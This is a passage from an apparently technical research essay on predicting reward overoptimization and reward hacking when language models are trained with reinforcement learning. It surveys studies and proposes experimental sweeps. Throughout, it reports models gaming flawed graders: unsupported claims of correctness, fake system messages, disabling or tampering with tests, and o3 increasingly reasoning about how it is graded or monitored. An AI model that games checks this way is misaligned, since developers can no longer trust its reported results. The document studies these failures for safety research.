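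Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) had found the same tendency in o3's written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, they report that passages where the model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it became more common during the same kind of training, in tests of both capability and alignment. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the situation looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The trend also appeared where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain it. More recent OpenAI runs showed a similar increase.

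Neither study measures a gold-reward curve, so neither can show that a small-run fit failed, but they do suggest a plausible way for one to fail. Gao and colleagues estimated β on policies that probably had little or no representation of a grader, and a policy that targets the grader might find the grader's errors faster. Even a modest change in β would matter. If α/β is 4, the reinforcement learning form puts the gold-reward peak at a distance of about 20, and raising β by a quarter moves the peak to about 9.

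### Many rewards, and rewards that change

Gao and colleagues' curves describe a policy trained against one fixed reward model, but frontier training is more complicated. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training that draws on human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks of mathematics and code. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* describes o3's training as a mixture of mathematics, code and tool use, and speculates that OpenAI also used language models as judges.

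When a run trains on a mixture of rewards, total KL doesn't measure how strongly it has optimized any one of them. KL is an average over prompts, so a policy can change a lot on coding tasks while hardly changing how it answers medical questions. Even if every reward followed its own curve exactly, the overall gold reward would depend on how the run divided its KL among them. Average gold reward could still be rising because of coding while gold reward on medical questions was well past its peak.

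The rewards can also affect each other. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, which happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned later models on some of those models' answers, and the later models mentioned the creatures too. A curve for the persona reward alone would not have predicted this spread.

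Developers also replace reward models as training proceeds. In Gao and colleagues' formula for training in stages, k rounds over a total distance d add

βd log k

to the final gold reward. This offsets some of the loss from unfamiliar answers but does nothing about noise. The predicted benefit is large. With α/β at 4, ten rounds would more than triple the gold reward at the distance where a single round peaks.

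The formula assumes that its coefficients stay constant and that distances from successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and based the second on how KL grew in their own runs. But if successive rounds pushed the policy in unrelated directions, adding the KLs instead of the distances would be more accurate, and four equal rounds would take the policy only twice as far as one.

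In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, which suggests that the coefficients changed, though in a helpful direction. Improvements began to level off after three rounds.

The most reliable approach was to restart from the original policy in every round and train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. But with restarts, the distances don't accumulate. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula requires, the policy overoptimized in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Shorter rounds might have avoided this, but the result is evidence against treating a long frontier run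 as a series of independent small ones.

### Whether attention to the grader lowers gold reward

Someone who expects small-run fits to transfer can accept the o3 findings and still doubt that they matter, since a change in what a policy attends to may not change its gold reward. Pursuing a high score from the grader leads to the same answers as pursuing the intended goal, except where the grader is wrong. Policies in small runs already find many of those errors by trial and error, so the fitted β may include most of the gold reward lost by exploiting them.

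Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports this reply. Over the stretch of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments. In one alignment test, the model increasingly reasoned about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall. Interconnects argues that overoptimization made o3 worse at language and at explaining itself, but no worse at getting results. If so, a gold reward based on results might never decline, though one based on the quality of explanations might decline.

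In a smaller experiment, a model showed awareness of the proxy in the same run in which its gold reward fell. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using an incomplete set of automatic tests with known loopholes as the proxy and the complete set as the gold measure. The gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%. When questioned about sample solutions, the model could often predict what the incomplete tests would accept by about step 47, well before the gold pass rate peaked.

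That order fits the idea that awareness of the proxy causes the fall, but longer training could also cause each separately. Beigi and colleagues therefore suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, which cut the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points. The suppression also made the model fail more often in ordinary ways, so it isn't clear that gold reward would recover.

They also tested what happens when developers fix a reward. After the model had learned to hack, 80 steps of training on the complete tests cut its hacking rate from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. Predictions from a curve fitted to a fresh policy would be badly wrong for a policy with that history, and frontier policies are trained on many rewards.

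To settle the matter at frontier scale, a developer would need to measure three things at several checkpoints of one large run: the KL, the gold reward as judged by people or a checker not used in training, and the difference in behavior between two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader. The reply would be right if gold reward stayed close to the small-run fit while that difference grew as much as it did in o3. It would be wrong if gold reward fell below the fit by more than a preset margin as the difference grew, while a similar run whose policy took little account of the grader stayed on the curve. The second run is necessary because a small-run fit could fail late in a large run for many other reasons.

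## The case for predicting each run's exploits instead of extrapolating a curve

A developer who doubts that an overoptimization curve will transfer can still use small runs to forecast which exploit a policy will learn under a given recipe, and at what step. The argument is that reinforcement learning amplifies what a policy already does. An exploit that dominates a run at step 500 may appear in one answer in a thousand at step 0, which is too rare to affect average gold reward. A curve fitted to early gold reward therefore contains almost no information about the exploit, but researchers can look for it in the starting policy's answers and count how often it appears.

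Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives an idea of how informative that count is. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word, with a different word in each run. When the starting policy used the word in 7.81% of its stories, the word took 11 steps to reach half of them. A starting rate of 1.56% took 18 steps, and 0.31% took 45. Even at 0.16%, the word had reached 47.7% of stories after 100 steps and was still spreading.

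The difficulty of the legitimate task also mattered. In other runs, the model had to follow a set of writing rules, and the secret word was the same throughout. The word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps when the model earned credit only for following every rule, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model could earn partial credit and improve gradually.

### Simulating a run before training

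On programming problems, a policy's starting rate of hacking was by itself a poor predictor of when hacking would become common. In *SimHack*, a Google Research project, one policy hacked more often than another before training but took much longer to reach onset, which the researchers define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. The onset also moved when they kept the policy the same and changed the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt. So they built a simulator that takes the whole training recipe as input.

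The simulator ignores the policy's weights. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, a hack or something else, such as code that doesn't run. The starting values come from sampling the real policy before training. At each simulated step, the simulator

1. picks the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws answers to them from the stored probabilities;
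2. compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, as the real training algorithm does (this is GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above the average of their group);
3. updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.

If S is the set of probabilities and B the batch of answers, the update has the form

new S ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

The α term strengthens or weakens behavior that a prompt already elicits, while the β term adds new behavior, so a hack on one prompt can spread to others. The researchers fit both terms to a few real reference runs by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. Their program applies the update to log-odds rather than directly to probabilities. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onsets, which is appropriate because real runs of the same recipe also differ.

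To test this, the researchers did 325 training runs under 33 recipes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. In the main environment, a policy could earn full reward by passing a hidden test suite or by supplying its own tests and passing those. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy under one recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter policy and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe.

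The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead used five of the real runs to predict the other five, the error was 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

Surprisingly, the simulation beat real runs of the same recipe, but the comparison gives the simulation an advantage. The median of five runs is a noisy estimate, whereas the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. Splitting ten runs in half also makes the halves differ more, because if one half gets the early onsets, the other gets the late ones. Both methods scored zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because its runs never reached 50% hacking and the researchers record such runs as reaching it at the final step. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for the simulation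 and 26.9% for the real runs. An error of 13% is still a good forecast across a nearly sevenfold difference in model size.

For a developer choosing when to stop, an early onset matters more than a typical one. The researchers therefore also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset. They used a score that penalizes forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as those that are too early. The simulator's forecasts scored only slightly better than those from the five real runs (7.9% against 8.3%, lower is better).

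The method takes little training compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger policy. But estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 answers to each of 992 prompts, or about a million answers, roughly twenty times as many as a typical run of the larger policy generates. A developer would need to do this only once for each starting policy and could then compare any number of recipes. The researchers compared prompt orderings this way. They designed several by hand and trained with the four that looked safest in simulation, and the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

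These results also show that a reward curve can miss differences in how runs earn their reward. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy only by its expected reward. Its theory predicts that average reward follows the same path however many answers GRPO draws per prompt, and the paper's training runs on mathematics roughly matched that prediction. In *SimHack*, hacking started earlier when GRPO drew more answers per prompt, probably because the policy came across rare hacks sooner. Both findings can be true, since two runs can earn the same reward in different ways.

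### Which exploit comes first

Each environment in *SimHack* had one known loophole. Many rewards have several, and a developer would want to know which one the policy will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with language-model judges, which compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and accept or reject it. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. A developer can find these flaws by testing the judge, but a policy can't learn an exploit it never produces.

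Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two measurements. A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow it, and its false-positive rate is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying both by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

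In one run, for example, the two main candidate exploits were an unsupported claim that the answer is correct and a fake system message. Each step had 256 answers.

| | Unsupported claim | Fake system message |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 1.40% | 1.87% |
| False-positive rate | 90% | 30% |
| Exposure | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The policy produced fake system messages more often, but the judge accepted unsupported claims three times as often. Exposure therefore predicted that the policy would exploit unsupported claims first, which it did.

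Exposure also gives a forecast of the timing. In earlier runs, the onset had come at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, as one would expect if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off. For this run, the fit predicted step 84, with a 90% window from 45 to 158, and the onset came at step 60. (Lyu and colleagues count an onset once an exploit's share of answers has risen by 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, a much lower bar than half of all answers.)

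The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and almost never hacked on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. Lyu and colleagues raised its propensity for the patterns by adding them to a short fine-tuning stage. They varied the dose of each pattern from run to run so that its propensity would not simply follow its false-positive rate.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, the more accurate of two related judges led to exploitation in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge was more easily fooled by two of the patterns.

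Ten more runs tested forecasts that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training. In four of them, they used a rule to block one pattern, as a developer might patch a known flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. In the other six, they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data instead of about a quarter. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from the false-positive rate or propensity. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six, and every onset fell inside its forecast window, though always earlier than the central forecast.

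The forecast plausibly failed because the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than it accepted the policy's answers overall (30% versus 26%). GRPO only reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it would have given the pattern little reinforcement. Subtracting the average acceptance rate from the score corrects for this, but in that run the corrected score led to a different prediction that was also wrong.

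Exposure also can't tell a developer whether any exploitation will happen. On easy problems there was none, even for patterns with exposures of up to 9.4. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives an accepted answer a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts 20%, as on hard problems, the weight is about 1.9. If it accepts 65%, as on easy ones, the weight is about 0.7, so each successful exploit changes the policy much less. This agrees with Prime Intellect's finding that the secret word spread fastest when the legitimate task was nearly impossible. A developer would need to know the difficulty of the training problems as well as the flaws in the judge.

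### Small models that rarely hack

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits, and others have had the same difficulty. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, describes about 750 programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers, covering 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems under many reinforcement learning settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

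The model family made a large difference. EleutherAI next fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

The training data a model sees before reinforcement learning also affects whether it learns to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained eight small open models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could also tamper with the test code or the puzzle itself. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After that, reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate of two models to between 80% and 90%, although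 Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat.

The fine-tuning may also have affected which exploit a model learned. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the cheating examples almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model not trained on them changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who uses a small model to stand in for a large one should give both the same fine-tuning data.

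Whether a policy learns to exploit the flawed checkers can depend heavily on how well its training problems match the exploits it already tends to use. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents about how to exploit these checkers. When asked to hack, it succeeded in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary model. Under reinforcement learning, it learned to exploit the checkers almost every time within tens of steps when many of the problems allowed the three kinds of exploit it already tended to use, but not when those problems were diluted with others.

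A small run with no hacking is weak evidence that a reward is safe for a larger model, because the small model may never have tried the exploit. When researchers plant exploits to get around this, they learn how a known exploit spreads, but not which exploits a frontier policy would find.

### Exploits that are rare or unknown

Both forecasting methods need a list of exploits and a reliable detector for each. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns, and *SimHack* tested two hand-picked loopholes. If a policy finds an exploit that isn't on the list, Lyu and colleagues' method can't identify it, and *SimHack*'s simulator would count it as something else or even as a correct answer.

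An exploit can also be on the list but too rare to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate rare exploit rates in GPT-OSS 20B without waiting for exploits to occur by chance. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to hack, then started the original model's answers with the opening words of the copy's reasoning. They counted the resulting exploits, giving less weight to openings the original model was unlikely to write. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. One reason is that most early exploits looked accidental, and a method that starts from deliberate hacking misses those. In 62.5% of the exploits at one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no mention of exploiting anything.

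The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the kinds of exploit that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that would not. But EleutherAI used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and the test mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on unrelated data. The researchers consider the test too easy. Beigi and colleagues measure how well a policy can predict what a flawed test will accept, which doesn't require an estimate for each exploit. This might warn of an exploit nobody has listed, but it wouldn't identify it.

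Even with an accurate starting rate, it isn't clear how long a rare exploit takes to spread. Prime Intellect found that, above a starting rate of about 1%, halving the rate added three to five steps. In Lyu and colleagues' fit, halving the propensity roughly doubles the onset step. For an exploit a thousand times rarer (about ten halvings), Prime Intellect's rule adds 30 to 50 steps, while Lyu and colleagues' fit multiplies the wait by more than a thousand. Prime Intellect's rarest words took longer than its rule implies, so the answer may be somewhere in between. Either way, forecasting rare exploits also requires extrapolating a curve beyond the data.

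### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not the ones that replace it. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern more often. Once an exploit fills most of a group, its reward largely determines the average that other answers have to beat, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still spread. Frontier runs last much longer than 300 steps, so their final exploit may often differ from their first.

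This also limits what a developer gains by patching the predicted exploit. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern exploited in an earlier run, the policy exploited a different one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

An onset forecast doesn't predict how much gold reward the policy will lose. The loss can be nearly total. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that an automatic verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. But hacking can also become common without any loss. In *SimHack*, a program that solves the problem still counts as a hack if the policy also supplies tampered tests, so gold reward, measured by the hidden test suite, could stay level past the onset. The simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, so it could in principle forecast gold reward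 in programming, but its main accuracy tests cover only the onset.

### A test on a much larger model

The largest policy in either forecasting study had 4 billion parameters. Open models would allow a much harder test before anyone tries a frontier run. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute produced consistent reward hacking in open models of up to 120 billion parameters. A team could fit a simulator to runs of a few billion parameters, then forecast when reward hacking would begin in a 120-billion-parameter policy trained on the same problems. The team should not plant exploits in the larger policy, since the forecast would then depend on which exploits the researchers chose.

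Before training, the team would sample the large policy, measure how often the reward accepts each listed exploit, and record which exploit they expect first and a window for its onset. During training, people would read a random sample of highly rewarded answers at each checkpoint to look for exploits that aren't on the list. If an unlisted exploit passed the onset threshold first, the forecast would fail, even if it was accurate about the listed ones. The team would also need several runs per recipe, because a single onset could fall inside a wide window by luck.

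The number of answers per step should vary between runs. Lyu and colleagues always used 256, so their results don't establish whether an exploit's onset depends on the number of rewarded examples in a step or on their share of the batch. Every first exploit in their main runs appeared at least about 30 times in 4,000 answers from the starting policy. If onset depends on the number, a frontier run with a hundred times as many answers per step could amplify exploits a hundred times rarer, and a sample of 4,000 answers would usually contain none of them.

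The team could use the same runs to compare this approach with the overoptimization curves. They would fit a curve to small runs to predict where gold reward, as measured by people or by a checker that training doesn't use, would peak. The exploit forecast would be the better guide if gold reward started to fall near the forecast onset of the exploits, well before the predicted peak. The curve would be the better guide if gold reward started to fall at the predicted peak while the listed exploits were still rare.

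## Does the curve keep its shape? Sweeps over several orders of magnitude

A team has to choose an overoptimization curve before comparing it with an exploit forecast, and the published data are consistent with several. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted win rates, for instance, a quadratic in d did about as well as the logarithmic form. Curves that fit the same runs equally well can peak in very different places.

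### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose a team trains a policy and scores it with a gold reward model between d = 5 and d = 10, or 25 to 100 nats of KL. Two curves with made-up coefficients describe the scores:

Logarithmic: R = d(1 − 0.2 ln d)

Quadratic: R = d(0.817 − 0.0277d)

The quadratic and logarithmic curves both give a gold reward of 3.4 at d = 5 and 5.4 at d = 10. Between those points, they differ by at most 0.09, or about 2% of the gain. But the quadratic curve peaks soon after the data end, while the logarithmic one keeps rising until d is about 55.

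Gao and colleagues also tried a family of curves that connects the two:

R = d(α − βd^γ)

With γ = 1, this is the quadratic form. As γ approaches zero, it approaches the logarithmic form, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches ln d. Their best fits to reinforcement learning runs had small values of γ, which is some evidence for the logarithmic form, at least under their recipe. The table adds a curve with γ = 0.5 through the same two points.

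| Curve | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at d = 20 | Gold reward at d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(1 − 0.2 ln d) | 55 | 2,980 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| d(1.013 − 0.1497√d) | 20 | 414 | 6.9 | −2.3 |
| d(0.817 − 0.0277d) | 15 | 217 | 5.3 | −28.4 |

If d grows in proportion to training steps, reaching d = 50 takes only five times as many steps as reaching d = 10. A developer who trusted the logarithmic curve would train that long and expect to double the gain. Under the quadratic curve, the policy would end up far worse than it started. (A fall of 28 standard deviations is hardly believable, so a real decline would probably level off somewhere.)

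A longer run would distinguish the two curves much better than more data inside the fitted range. If gold reward varied by 0.1 between repeats of the same run, the team would need about five repeats to bring the standard error down to half of the largest gap between the curves in that range. At d = 20 the gap is 2.7, so a single run would be enough to tell the curves apart. They also differ by 0.2 at d = 2, but the logarithmic form is known to be wrong near the start, so a poor fit there is weak evidence about the peak.

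One long run isn't enough to establish the curve's shape, because the best-fitting form may depend on the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the run that leveled off after step 200 used mathematics problems with 5,000 coding problems mixed in. The same Qwen model, trained on mathematics alone, stayed closer to the law that keeps rising.

### Building the sweep

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ in a few chosen settings. Each combination of settings is a cell, and the team repeats each cell with several random seeds. The team fits the rival curves to the cells that use little compute, and doesn't look at the gold scores of the cells that use the most until it has finalized its predictions.

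Policy size and run length are the most important axes, since frontier training goes beyond the published experiments on both. Varying them in a grid also shows what happens when both grow together. Every run in the grid should use the same prompts in the same order, and the same algorithm, proxy and gold measure. The policies should come from one model family and have the same fine-tuning data.

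The reward model adds two more axes, its size and the number of comparisons it learns from. Gao and colleagues suspected that these reduce to one, the loss on held-out comparisons, so that two reward models with the same loss would resist optimization equally well regardless of their size and data. They found only weak evidence for this. A few extra cells in the sweep could test it by pairing a small reward model trained on many comparisons with a larger one that reaches the same loss on fewer.

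A long run's checkpoints can stand in for separately trained shorter runs, but only if the learning rate stays constant. In *SimHack*, the learning rate fell during each run, so a halfway checkpoint is not equivalent to the end of a run half as long. Khatri and colleagues kept theirs constant after a short warm-up.

Compute should grow by a constant factor from one cell to the next, and a factor of about three works well. All the smaller cells together then use less than half as much compute as the largest, so leaving some out would save little. Wider spacing can also miss reversals. In the experiments on the game Craftax in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, the larger network was ahead at 10^14 and 10^15 operations but behind at 3 × 10^14, which one budget per factor of ten would have missed.

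A sweep that keeps the recipe the same should still vary the batch size with compute. In those experiments, the best batch size grew about sixfold in Starpilot and threefold in Craftax for every hundredfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches perform better early in training but reach a lower ceiling. A team that tuned the batch size on short runs and then froze it would hurt performance in its largest cells, and might mistake the result for overoptimization. It should use the small cells to work out how the best settings change with compute, then apply that rule to every cell.

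The settings that score best in a large search are often just lucky. The game researchers tried 1,372 combinations of compute budget, network size, batch size and learning rate, then repeatedly resampled the seeds, recorded which settings won each time, and fitted their rule to all the winners. At ten times the compute used for fitting, the rule's settings scored within about 2% of the best ones in both games.

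Ten seeds per low-compute cell and three to five per sealed cell would be a reasonable compromise. *SimHack* used ten per recipe in its main test, and Khatri and colleagues estimated their margin of error from three. The team should publish every run, because a collapse of gold reward in one seed out of ten is one of the things the sweep is meant to find. Averaging only the middle half of the runs, as the game researchers did, limits the influence of outliers, but it would be a mistake here because it would hide such a collapse.

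### Comparing the rival forms

The team fits each form to the cheap cells, one policy size at a time, and extends the trend in the coefficients to the sealed cells. Besides the three curves above, the candidates should include a plateau and a sudden break. For the plateau, the team can use Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve with d in place of compute:

R = A / (1 + (s/d)^B)

As before, A is the ceiling and B is the steepness, and s is the distance at which gold reward reaches half of A. If this form fits best, gold reward levels off but never falls, so optimizing for too long wastes compute without making the policy worse.

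A sudden break, where the curve is smooth up to some distance and then drops, is harder to include because data from before the drop don't show where it will occur. An exploit forecast can be used to predict that distance if the team converts the forecast onset from a training step into a distance.

The team then chooses the form that predicts the sealed cells with the least error. Comparing the fits themselves would favor forms with more coefficients, which nearly always fit better. A flexible form that has only fitted the noise in the low-compute cells will predict the sealed ones badly. The team should average the errors over runs, not checkpoints, because neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same measurement.

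The errors can be compared with two baselines. The first is a naive forecast that gold reward stays at its last fitted value, which any useful curve should beat. The second is the error from using half of a cell's seeds to predict the other half. A functional form with an error close to this predicts about as well as rerunning the cell would.

Refitting each form without the earliest data is also worthwhile. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, their power law's ceiling fell from 1.0 to 0.74, while their S-shaped curve's ceiling stayed the same. A team can run this check before it unseals anything, and a form whose peak moves a long way probably won't transfer.

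If the predictions fail, refitting the forms to the unsealed cells helps explain why. If the logarithmic form fits the largest policy well, but with a different β than the trend implied, the curve has kept its shape and only the trend in the coefficients was wrong. A team could correct that trend with runs at a few more policy sizes. If none of the smooth forms fits with any coefficients, the shape has changed, and more small runs won't help.

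### Controls

The gold measure should be stronger than the largest policy. Otherwise the policy may write answers whose faults the gold model can't detect, and the measured peak will come later than the true one. Gao and colleagues' larger policy was the same size as their gold model. Aouad and colleagues left a wider margin, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a 4-billion-parameter policy. Outside researchers who train small open models can use a much stronger model as the judge, but a developer training its best model has no stronger one, so it would need automatic checkers or human judges.

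The team should also record several measures of optimization, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting proxy or gold reward. Plotting against proxy reward makes best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike than plotting against KL does, but it would separate some runs whose gold reward curves match when plotted against KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL without improving gold reward. It makes sense to fit every form against KL, proxy reward and training steps, and to see which measure predicts the sealed cells best.

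One arm of the sweep should refresh the reward model during training, as developers do in practice. With the logarithmic curve from the example, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that four rounds would raise gold reward at d = 50 from 10.9 to 24.7, with the second, third and fourth rounds adding 6.9, 4.1 and 2.9. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that each round of retraining helps less than the one before, so the arm has to test how large the gains are. Refreshing also means collecting more comparisons, which would improve a reward model even if it were trained only once. For a fair test, the single-round runs should get the same total number of comparisons at the start.

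Another arm should change only the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues raised their predicted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. In their finished recipe, though, reversing most of the choices hardly moved the ceiling, so the effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. Those ceilings are pass rates, and nobody has published the same comparison for the peak of a separate gold reward. If a new algorithm moves the peak by more than the margin of error, developers would have to refit the curve every time they changed their training code, which frontier labs do often.

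### What each view predicts

Testing the exploit view requires one more arm, which repeats some cells with the same prompts in a different order, because prompt order changed the onset in *SimHack*. A curve in d does not depend on prompt order, so it predicts the same peak for both versions. The team can use a simulator to choose two orders with very different forecast onsets.

| View | Prediction for the sealed cells | Result that would refute it |
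|---|---|---|
| Small-run fits transfer | Gold reward stays within the margin of a smooth curve fitted to the cheap cells, even for the largest policy in its longest runs | Every smooth curve misses by more than the margin in most seeds |
| Small-run fits fail | Gold reward follows the fit in the cells closest to the fitted range, then drops below it as policies grow or runs lengthen | The curve that looked best in the cheap cells stays within the margin in every sealed cell |
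| Exploits have to be forecast run by run | Gold reward starts to fall near the forecast onset of a listed exploit, so the two prompt orders have different peaks | Both orders peak at the same d, or gold reward falls while the listed exploits are still rare |

The results could support more than one view. Smooth curves might fit most of the grid and fail only where an exploit dominates, which would be a reason to forecast exploits as well as use the curves.

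The test can also refute the first view more easily than the second. One clear failure in the sealed cells would show that a small-run fit can't be relied on, while a success would show only that the fit holds up to the largest policy in the sweep. Someone who expects trouble when policies become capable enough to manipulate the grader could reply that these policies were too weak, as Gao and colleagues said of theirs. A wider sweep makes that reply less convincing, but only a frontier run could answer it completely.

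### What a sweep would cost

No one has published how much compute such a sweep would take, so the totals here are rough estimates based on individual runs in two studies. *SimHack* used Nvidia A100 chips, and a run of about 200 steps in its main environment took 13 GPU-hours for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 49 for the 4-billion one. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for about 4,000, 16,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, and a much larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000, on newer GB200 chips. GPU-hours on the two chips are not equivalent.

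| | Minimal version (A100 GPU-hours) | Full version (GB200 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap cells | 0.6B policy: 10 standard runs and 5 runs ten times as long; 4B policy: 10 standard runs. Total 1,270 | 8B policy: 5 runs of 4,000 hours and 3 of 16,000. Total 68,000 |
| Sealed cells | 4B policy: 5 runs ten times as long. Total 2,450 | 8B policy: 3 runs of 100,000 hours; mixture-of-experts policy: 3 of 50,000. Total 450,000 |
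| Three control arms (refreshed reward model, new algorithm, new prompt order) | Each arm: 3 long runs at both policy sizes. Total 5,580 | Each arm: 3 runs of 16,000 hours with the 8B policy. Total 144,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 662,000 |

The minimal version would take about as much compute as the 325 runs that *SimHack* reports. The longest runs in this version would have ten times the standard number of steps, so if KL keeps growing with the square of the steps, they would cover a hundredfold range of KL, enough to tell the curves in the example apart. However, the range of policy sizes is less than sevenfold, so this version tests longer runs much better than larger policies.

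The full version would take around 1.7 times the compute of Khatri and colleagues' whole study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Retraining the small policies from the minimal version under the same recipe would add very little to the total and stretch the range to nearly four orders of magnitude in GPU-hours. The six sealed runs would use about two thirds of the total compute. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours, on a different chip, for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model from early 2025. The largest cells would therefore be comparable to a leading open model's training run at that time, but much smaller than frontier labs' current runs.

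Both totals leave out tuning, failed runs, and the training and use of the reward models. *SimHack* also used short answers of at most 1,536 tokens and trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model. With long reasoning or full training, the minimal version would probably cost several times more.

### What best-of-n can test cheaply

Best-of-n is much cheaper because the policy never changes. A team draws one large pool of N answers per prompt and scores each answer with the gold model once. For each proxy, it ranks the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The answer in position i is the best of n randomly chosen answers with probability

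C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the expected result for every n up to N, with no further sampling.

Aouad and colleagues used this method on a pool of about a million answers. Twenty of *SimHack*'s 4-billion-parameter runs generate about as many, so if the answers are of similar length, generating the pool would take at most about 1,000 A100 GPU-hours. The same pool works for any number of proxies, since a new one only has to score the existing answers. This makes best-of-n a good way to test how scaling depends on the reward model, for example whether the trend in β continues beyond the 3 billion parameters that Gao and colleagues reached. It can also distinguish between rival functional forms. Paired tests favored √log M over log M for Aouad and colleagues' two larger proxies but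 were inconclusive for the smallest.

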